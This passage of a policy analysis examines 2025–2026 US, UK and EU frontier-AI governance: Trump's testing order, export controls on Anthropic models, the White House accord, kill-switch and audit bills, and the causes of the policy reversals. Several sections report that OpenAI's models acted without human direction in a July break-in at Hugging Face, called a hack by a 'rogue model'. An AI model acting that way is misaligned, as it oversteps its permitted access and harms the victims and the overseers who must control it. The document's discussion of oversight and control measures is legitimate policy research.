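The White House drafted a similar order and invited the leaders of five AI companies to the Oval Office for May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly raised the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of Trump's movement had asked him to make testing mandatory.

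Trump signed the executive order on June 2. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days of early access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the system, including a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical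 infrastructure, who will receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, so the government may have the model for considerably longer before its public release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order sets no penalty for developers that do not participate.

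OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. A week later, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The gap in CAISI's publications was therefore at least partly deliberate.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until July 1. Americans lost access too, probably because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside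 the United States, and a company with millions of users cannot easily check each person's nationality.

An Amazon report about a jailbreak apparently prompted the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government had not used any formal test or agreed threshold, and had little chance to, because the benchmark in the June order was not due until August.

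Commerce may simply have seen a serious danger and used the only legal tool available. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. After a contract disagreement, it had designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, until a court temporarily blocked both measures. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article by Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate.

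It was also an odd reversal for an administration that had refused since May 2025 to enforce Biden's export control on model weights. That control at least had a published compute threshold, but the administration now used export law against two particular models without publishing one.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

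OpenAI agreed to the short delay of 12 days, but the request came two weeks after Commerce had shown its power over a company's products.

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to the document or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent in September, when the White House requested that new models be kept from British testers. Several senators asked for information, but in November the administration was still refusing to release any, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

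### The White House accord

The order dealt mainly with people who might use AI to attack computers. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's models acted without human direction. In late September, Axios described the preceding period as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief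 executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has a wider job. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period should end in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

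The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the task force and agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House said these controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

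These steps are specific, and they address the right subject after the summer's incidents. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. There is also no published deadline for releasing the results. Illinois law already requires the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit, so some of the signatories would have had to hire an auditor anyway.

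### How the new system compares with Biden's order

The table sets the reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025 beside the three main parts of the 2026 system.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Export controls of June 12 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act; reports mandatory | Presidential order; participation voluntary | Export control law; mandatory | Voluntary pledge |
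| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, owners of large clusters | Developers of models that the NSA director designates | Anthropic, for two models | Six companies |
| What the government sees | Training plans, security measures, ownership of weights, companies' test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days before partners get it | Nothing new | No regular access specified |
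| Which risks count | Biological, cyber, influence, self-replication, loss of control | Cyber capabilities | Apparently cyber misuse after a jailbreak | Mainly models acting outside their limits |
| Public transparency | Published rules, confidential answers | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | No published criteria | Published pledges, no duty to publish audits |
| Power to delay a release | None | None in the order, but OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request | Forced a withdrawal for 19 days | None |

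The new system lets the government examine more than Biden's 2023 order did. Under that order, a company described its own tests, and the government largely had to trust the results. Officials can now run a model and try to break it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than the 2023 order. CAISI also tested models under Biden, but Executive Order 14409 connects testing to a decision about who receives a model first.

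The benchmark also comes closer to the scientists' preference for rules that depend on capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been below Biden's general threshold, however good it was at hacking, but the NSA can designate it under the order. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted stricter requirements to take effect automatically when a model reached a known milestone. A designation triggers no duty, however, and developers cannot see the threshold.

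The scientists wanted governments to be ready to halt the deployment of AI models. In June the United States forced a company to withdraw two models, but its only preparation was having an existing law that it could stretch to cover the case.

In other ways the government has less visibility into frontier AI than it did in 2024. No federal rule requires developers to report planned training runs or large computing clusters. Biden's order covered both biological and hacking risks, but the new designation would exclude a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if it was mediocre at hacking. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements.

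The 2026 system differs most from the scientists' plan before and after a model's release. The scientists wanted auditors inside companies from the start of development, and they wanted developers to have to show that their models were safe. The 2026 system mostly begins when a finished model is nearly ready for partners, and it doesn't require developers to prove anything. It also doesn't require them to report incidents. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If reporting had been mandatory, officials might have learned of the attack from the developer instead of the victim.

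The NSA has the technical staff and large budget that the scientists had said regulators would need, and that CAISI lacks. But it is an intelligence agency with its own interest in powerful hacking tools, so it is an awkward choice to decide which tools others may have.

### Licensing without a law, or a light touch?

The administration says the system is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this, since a company that refuses to take part breaks no rule. The administration also presents the order as a continuation of its earlier policy. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists Trump's removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among his achievements.

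Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS also considered the order mild. They doubted that it would change much, because five leading developers already let CAISI test their models. They saw the cut from 90 days to 30 as proof that those who wanted to move fast still dominated the White House, and they thought the public wanted more regulation than the order provided. However, their article assessed only the order as signed, not the export controls of June 12 or the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

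The opposing view rests on those two events. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, argued when Trump signed the order that it would in practice require companies to get approval. On June 26, he wrote in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Conner reached the same conclusion from the political left. He mainly fears that a president could abuse secret rules by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's, or by giving a friendly political party early access.

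Tillipman, who studies government procurement, describes how purchasing decisions can quietly make a voluntary system compulsory. The big developers all sell to the government or want to. An agency choosing between two AI suppliers can give a better rating to the one that has taken part in the review, and later make participation a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, developed this way, from guidance to agencies into a practical necessity for selling to them, and finally into law. Tillipman expects suppliers further down the chain to face the same demands through their customers' contracts.

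There is also a legal objection to the word "licensing". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one. This is persuasive about a formal system, but less reassuring to a company that must decide at short notice whether to defy the administration, since a lawsuit can outlast the commercial life of a model.

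On the evidence, "licensing" describes the effects of the government's actions in June and July fairly well but makes the process sound too orderly. Licence applicants normally know the requirements and can appeal against the decision, but OpenAI received a decision without knowing the requirements or being able to appeal. Conner goes too far in suggesting that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing a request, because no public evidence shows that Anthropic had refused one. Two cases within a month, both before the framework was finished, do not establish that every later release needed approval. Only the framework and the government's dealings with companies since August could settle that, and both are secret.

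Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, when they warned that without an agreed process, the government would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The export controls came 17 days after that warning. By the end of June, some in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

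Tillipman's alternative would meet many of these objections. CAISI would publish the standard and the general method, accredited outside firms would do much of the testing, and the NSA would contribute threat information in a classified annex. The test questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass, but companies, Congress and the courts would at least know what a designation meant.

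### What Congress is considering

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four other House members on July 23. It grew out of a broader 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would also have overridden state AI laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. It places more duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period,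 would also face assessments by independent verification organisations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these organisations, but not the models themselves, and could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill's rules on incidents are much stronger than those in California's law. The theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified.

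Two details of the bill are weaker. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If training algorithms keep improving at the rate that Bengio and colleagues cited, models with today's dangerous abilities could fall below the threshold within a year or two because they would take less compute to train. The bill also treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which could allow risks that few people would accept from a power station. For example, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass this test, because the expected loss is $10 billion.

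The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would presumably displace state rules on these subjects, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace them with a federal standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill better than an earlier proposal but wanted critical changes, according to its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

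The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems in an emergency. California's governor had vetoed such a requirement in 2024. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown, suspension or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The response would have to match the severity of the incident, and companies would have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, compared with $1 million in California.

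*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill partly as a response to the Anthropic episode, in which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Clear legal authority would improve on that, though it would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. In August Lieu was pressing for the bill to pass by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have reached a vote.

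Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21. The bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to an Axios report cited by Tech Policy Press.

Anthropic has been circulating its own proposal, which Politico published on October 16. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement would protect companies from orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but would make it hard to act on a serious but uncertain danger. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that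 provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

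## What drove the reversals of 2025?

In May 2025 the Republican majority in the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Little more than a year later, a Republican congressman was co-sponsoring compulsory audits of frontier developers, and the Trump administration had forced a company to withdraw two models. A good explanation of the rollback has to be consistent with that shift and point to causes that came before the decisions. It should also help show why Washington, London and Brussels reversed different measures.

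### A promise from the 2024 campaign

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, only weeks after Biden signed his order, Trump promised to cancel it if he won and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform the following July, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

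Three days after the revocation, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) described Trump as "fulfilling his promise". It gave three reasons: the order's requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome", they threatened American technological leadership, and AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

Trump's campaign promise is by far the best explanation for the end of Executive Order 14110. The promise had been public for more than a year, and he kept it on his first day. His stated reasons suggest that the reporting duty for frontier models was not what bothered him most. In Iowa he complained about speech, and the Republican platform added ideology, but neither has much to do with telling the Commerce Department about a training run. Frazier, writing the day after the revocation, expected Trump's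 own order to leave out safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias. The reporting duty may have ended largely because Biden had put it in the same document as his civil rights provisions, although the White House's complaint about "government control" of AI development also covers it.

The promise explains little outside the United States. In Britain, Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for frontier developers, then put them off. The EU's new Commission had the same president as the old one.

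### What companies and investors spent

Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation, as Fortune (2024) reported during the campaign. Many critics go further and say that the industry bought the rollback.

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* that eight technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent $26.3 million of this, a record for the company. OpenAI spent about $3 million, up roughly 70 percent, and the chip designer Nvidia spent nearly $5 million, up from $640,000. Issue One's year-on-year figures imply that the eight companies' combined spending rose only about 11 percent, from about $64 million in 2024. These totals cover all of the companies' federal lobbying, including on issues other than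 AI, such as children's online safety and the forced sale of TikTok.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure could be too high, because some of the lobbying filings also listed other subjects, or too low, because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. The money came from more than one side. The record labels' trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million, partly to defend copyright against AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes strict AI rules, paid about the same amount, which was more than three times what it had paid in 2024. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, advises Trump.

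Campaign money came later, in August 2025, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to spend $100 million, oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and follow the approach of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that it raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Brockman, his wife, and the firm's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

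When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Trump had already revoked Biden's order, the Paris summit was over, both institutes had new names and the Senate had voted on the moratorium, so the network can't have caused any of that. It could have influenced the December order against state laws, which shared its aim. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. But Sacks already wanted to override state laws and had pushed for the moratorium, so the White House needed little persuading. The money may have bought access, and it did reward an administration that agreed with the donors.

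Industry influence in 2025 worked mainly through officials who could act alone, and lobbying did worst when it needed votes. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that two of Trump's technology advisers supported it, but it still lost.

By 2026 AI money was also funding opposing political networks. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in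 South Carolina*). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including safety standards and export controls (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*).

The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. These figures come from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which used the EU's transparency register (Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The same groups later compared the industry's demands "article by article" with the Digital Omnibus proposals, which also covered privacy law, and concluded that Big Tech had shaped the proposals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging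 from large tech companies* (2026).

The changes to the AI Act don't seem to have been written to suit large American companies. The rules for general-purpose models apply directly to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a law written for those companies would surely have started there, but the Omnibus left these rules alone. The main relief went to makers and users of high-risk systems, who include many European manufacturers. Large American companies also benefited, because they sell high-risk systems too.

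Lobbying probably had more effect on the code of practice. Campaigners complained in April 2025 that the large developers had privileged access to its drafting, while other groups could often do little more in workshops than upvote questions with emojis (Euronews (2025)). Some of the code's safety provisions became weaker between drafts.

### Rivalry with China and the DeepSeek shock

Fear of falling behind China was part of the case against Biden's order before Trump returned to office. In 2024, according to the Washington Examiner, critics warned that the order put America's future dominance over rivals like China at risk. Vance made a similar argument in Paris. If one country slows its developers and another does not, the second may end up with the more powerful technology and use it for surveillance or war.

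DeepSeek made this fear more vivid. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price, and let anyone download the weights. A week later Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. But DeepSeek had nothing to do with his revocation of Biden's order, which he had promised more than a year earlier and carried out the same day R1 was released.

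The release of a cheap Chinese model could have influenced later events, such as Vance's warning in Paris about cheap technology from authoritarian countries and the instruction for CAISI to examine foreign models, but how much is unclear. Competition from such a model is a reason to remove burdens from American companies, but also to tighten controls on chips and guard American model weights more closely.

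The administration's record on chips does not fit the China explanation very well. It refused to enforce Biden's worldwide licensing system and, as Bloomberg Government notes, approved sales of sophisticated AI chips to China. A government whose overriding aim was to stay ahead of China would have had good reason to keep the chips at home, although supporters of such sales argue, perhaps rightly, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Nvidia's interest in selling the chips explains this record at least as well as competition with China does.

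The United States was also already competing with China when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and his administration used national security to justify collecting reports from developers. Rivalry with China has served as an argument for both more oversight and less.

### Europe's worry about growth

The European reversal has a different history. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, to study why Europe's economy was falling behind. Draghi's report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, came out in September 2024, two months before Trump's election.

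Draghi's report describes how start-ups struggle to grow in Europe. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that became worth more than $1 billion, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. American companies received 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. The causes Draghi listed included around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that only large companies, often foreign ones, could afford to comply with the rules.

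His example from the AI Act was the extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This was an odd choice, because few young companies can afford a training run that large, so the requirements don't apply to most of the firms he was worried about.

A year later, Draghi, a leading advocate of lighter regulation, had stopped objecting to the model rules. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports a speech of September 16, 2025, in which he said that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". He now wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed two months later, closely followed this division between the model rules and the high-risk stage. The speech did not start the process,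 since the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying its digital laws on the same day.

*Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces how the report became policy. The new Commission made competitiveness a priority for 2024 to 2029, and in 2025 the Polish and Danish governments, which chaired the Council in turn, both made simplification one of their aims. Competitiveness was also a concern at the Paris summit. Von der Leyen said there that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", and Macron used his role as host to attract investment to France, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

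Marcelin doubts that simpler rules will be enough to raise innovation. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, when Google and Facebook were already growing, and still produced no equivalent. This suggests that something else held Europe back, and Marcelin names two common explanations, the lack of a single digital market and of a single capital market. In his report, Draghi also blames fragmented markets. Delaying the high-risk rules may therefore do little for growth, even though the desire for growth led to the delay.

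This explanation fits Europe well. It came first, governments and companies supported it, and Draghi's later version matches the parts of the Act that changed. It may also apply to Britain, where the government announced its institute's new name in a press release about growth. But ministers gave security as the reason for the name, and their private reasons are unclear.

### American pressure on EU rules

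Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 several politicians who had helped write the AI Act feared that the EU would weaken its rules for general-purpose models under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

The Trump administration put pressure on the EU. In April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code of practice as drafted, and several European governments received it too (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025)). The letter called the code "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. In late summer, after the EU and the US had reached a trade deal, Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies.

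Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the most explicit offer on November 24, during a visit to Brussels. He told Bloomberg that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on both metals. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* describes his request more mildly, saying he urged a "balanced approach". Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, answered the same day that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)).

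Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the offer cannot have prompted the proposal. The letter and the tariff threat did come first, but this explanation does not account well for which rules the EU relaxed. The letter was aimed at the code for advanced models, which the Commission published less than three months later. The Omnibus instead delayed the high-risk rules, which European companies had been asking the Commission to pause.

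American pressure seems to have added to the push towards simplification rather than started it. The letter might still have softened the code, since it arrived between the March draft and the final version, which was weaker in some respects. But the drafters had made the assessment of discrimination risks optional before the letter arrived. In May an EU official said that American companies were "very proactive" and had not changed their attitude with the new administration (Euronews (2025)), though the Commission had an interest in sounding calm. The Commission's withdrawal of the AI liability proposal fits this view, because the proposal had stalled long before Trump took office.

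Whether trade pressure also played a part in Britain's renaming of its institute is unclear.

### Had the feared harms failed to appear?

Another argument for the rollback is that experts had raised a false alarm. In 2023 prominent scientists warned of catastrophe, but none followed over the next two years, even as models improved a great deal. If the forecasts were too gloomy, governments had accepted the burdens of early rules to guard against dangers that might never come. The French summit organisers and Britain's technology secretary expressed some of this thinking in early 2025.

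The argument is a weak criticism of the scientists' plan. The plan's forecast covered this decade and the next, so two years without a disaster are little evidence against it. The American reporting duty was also aimed at models larger than almost any released before the revocation, so the lack of disasters from smaller models could not show that the duty was unnecessary.

This argument does not explain Trump's promise either, because he made it in December 2023, before anyone had time to compare the forecasts with events. The argument does not appear in the platform's passage on AI or in the White House's explanation of January 2025. Its influence on later decisions, in Washington or elsewhere, is unclear. It also cannot explain why American, British and European officials differed, since they were all watching the same models.

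### Why the United States changed course again

The American policy change of 2026 is the closest this history comes to an experiment. The president, his party and the rivalry with China were the same as before, and the industry was spending more on politics. The new factor was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

The people who reacted were not the industry's usual critics. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the financial system, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who rarely dealt with AI, was receptive to his concerns. These officials now saw a concrete danger to institutions they were responsible for.

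Axios also describes personnel changes that could be another explanation for the turn. Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Both had shaped the hands-off policy. This probably made it easier to change course, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some officials who stayed changed their behaviour. In June 2025 Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as a pretext for regulation. A year later he signed the letter that placed two Anthropic models under export controls on national security grounds. Sacks also still had enough influence in May 2026 to persuade Trump to cancel the first signing of the cybersecurity order.

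Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason for that cancellation, then signed a milder version of the order 12 days later. Rivalry with China helped weaken the order but did not prevent it.

The table applies the three tests to each explanation. "Unclear" means that evidence is missing, not that the explanation was found to be wrong.

| Explanation | Did it come before the decision? | Does it explain the differences between the US, UK and EU? | Does it fit the US turn of 2026? |
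|---|---|---|---|
| Republican promise to repeal the order | Yes, by more than a year | For the US only | No, the same president was in office |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Lobbying did; the super PACs came too late for most decisions | Poorly for the EU, where the model rules survived; unclear for the UK | Poorly, since spending rose as oversight returned |
| Rivalry with China | Yes; DeepSeek's R1 came too late for the revocation, and its later effect is unclear | Poorly | Only as a reason why the order was mild |
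| Europe's worry about growth | Yes | Yes for the EU; unclear for the UK | Does not apply |
| US trade pressure on the EU | Partly; the steel offer came after the Omnibus proposal | Poorly, since the rules the US letter attacked survived; unclear for the UK | Does not apply |
| Feared harms had not appeared | Not for the revocation; unclear for later decisions | No | Yes, officials acted once they saw a dangerous ability |

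No single cause passes all three tests. The campaign promise explains the revocation, and the growth agenda explains the Omnibus. Industry money seems to have strengthened positions that officials already held. The argument about missing harms did little to bring about the revocation, but it fits the later turn better than any other cause does.

### Did voters want the rollback?

Trump announced his plan before the election, so his supporters could claim a mandate, but few people can have voted for him because of it. AI was not yet a top concern for American voters in 2024, as Fortune noted that summer, and the promise was one sentence in a long platform that opened with immigration and inflation.

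Polls suggest that most Americans would have preferred to keep some rules. Issue One, a campaign group, cites a survey in which roughly 80 percent supported rules to ensure AI safety and data security even if these slow development. The figure is second-hand, and the question combines two subjects, so someone worried only about stolen credit card numbers might have said yes. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by Bloomberg Government, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but this does not show support for any particular law. Neither result suggests that the public wanted oversight of frontier models to end.

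By the autumn of 2026, public opinion had become a political problem for the industry. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two AI super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but largely avoided competitive races in the general election, which received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become, mostly because of data centres and the threat to jobs.

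The results in November were poor for both networks. Stan reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First, a rival of the networks, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans it backed lost too, quite possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

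These votes were more about electricity bills, land and jobs than about models that escape human control. Public anger also only partly explains Trump's turn in 2026, because his June order dealt with hacking and did nothing about the complaints voters raised most often. The coming elections may have made the order easier to sign.

### Why some measures were easier to undo

The motives show why governments wanted to retreat. How far they got depended a great deal on the legal form of each measure.

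| Legal form | Example | Who had to agree to undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Executive Order 14110 | The president | Trump ended it in a day |
| Unfinished proposal | AI Liability Directive | The European Commission | The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025 and completed it in October |
| Voluntary pledge | Seoul commitments | Each company, for itself | Several companies weakened their promises to pause |
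| Statute | EU AI Act | The Commission, the Parliament and the Council | Delays and amendments took about eight months, and the frontier duties stayed |

A president can end an executive order with a signature, and an unfinished proposal can be dropped with even less notice. The European Commission withdrew its proposed liability directive without a vote in the Parliament.

Voluntary pledges weaken slowly, and this is hard to notice because a company can keep its framework on its website while changing the conditions under which it would stop.

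A statute is harder to undo partly because many people have to vote on the change, and they want something in return. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council rejected some of the cuts in the Omnibus and added new bans. Supporters of the American moratorium faced the same obstacle because they needed Congress to pass a federal statute to override the state ones.

Legal form is not a fully independent cause, though. Biden relied on an executive order because Congress had not passed a law, partly because support was thin. Measures with weak political support tend to take weak legal forms, so some of them would have been vulnerable in any form. Strong support can also protect a measure that has no legal force. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, and either side could have withdrawn in 2025. They continued because the administration wanted to know what the models could do and the companies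 wanted a good relationship with the government.

Some supporters of the revocation objected to the order's form as well as its content. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, said that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). People who want lasting oversight of frontier models have reason to agree, because Trump's own system for reviewing new models also rests on an executive order, which the next president could revoke on the first day.
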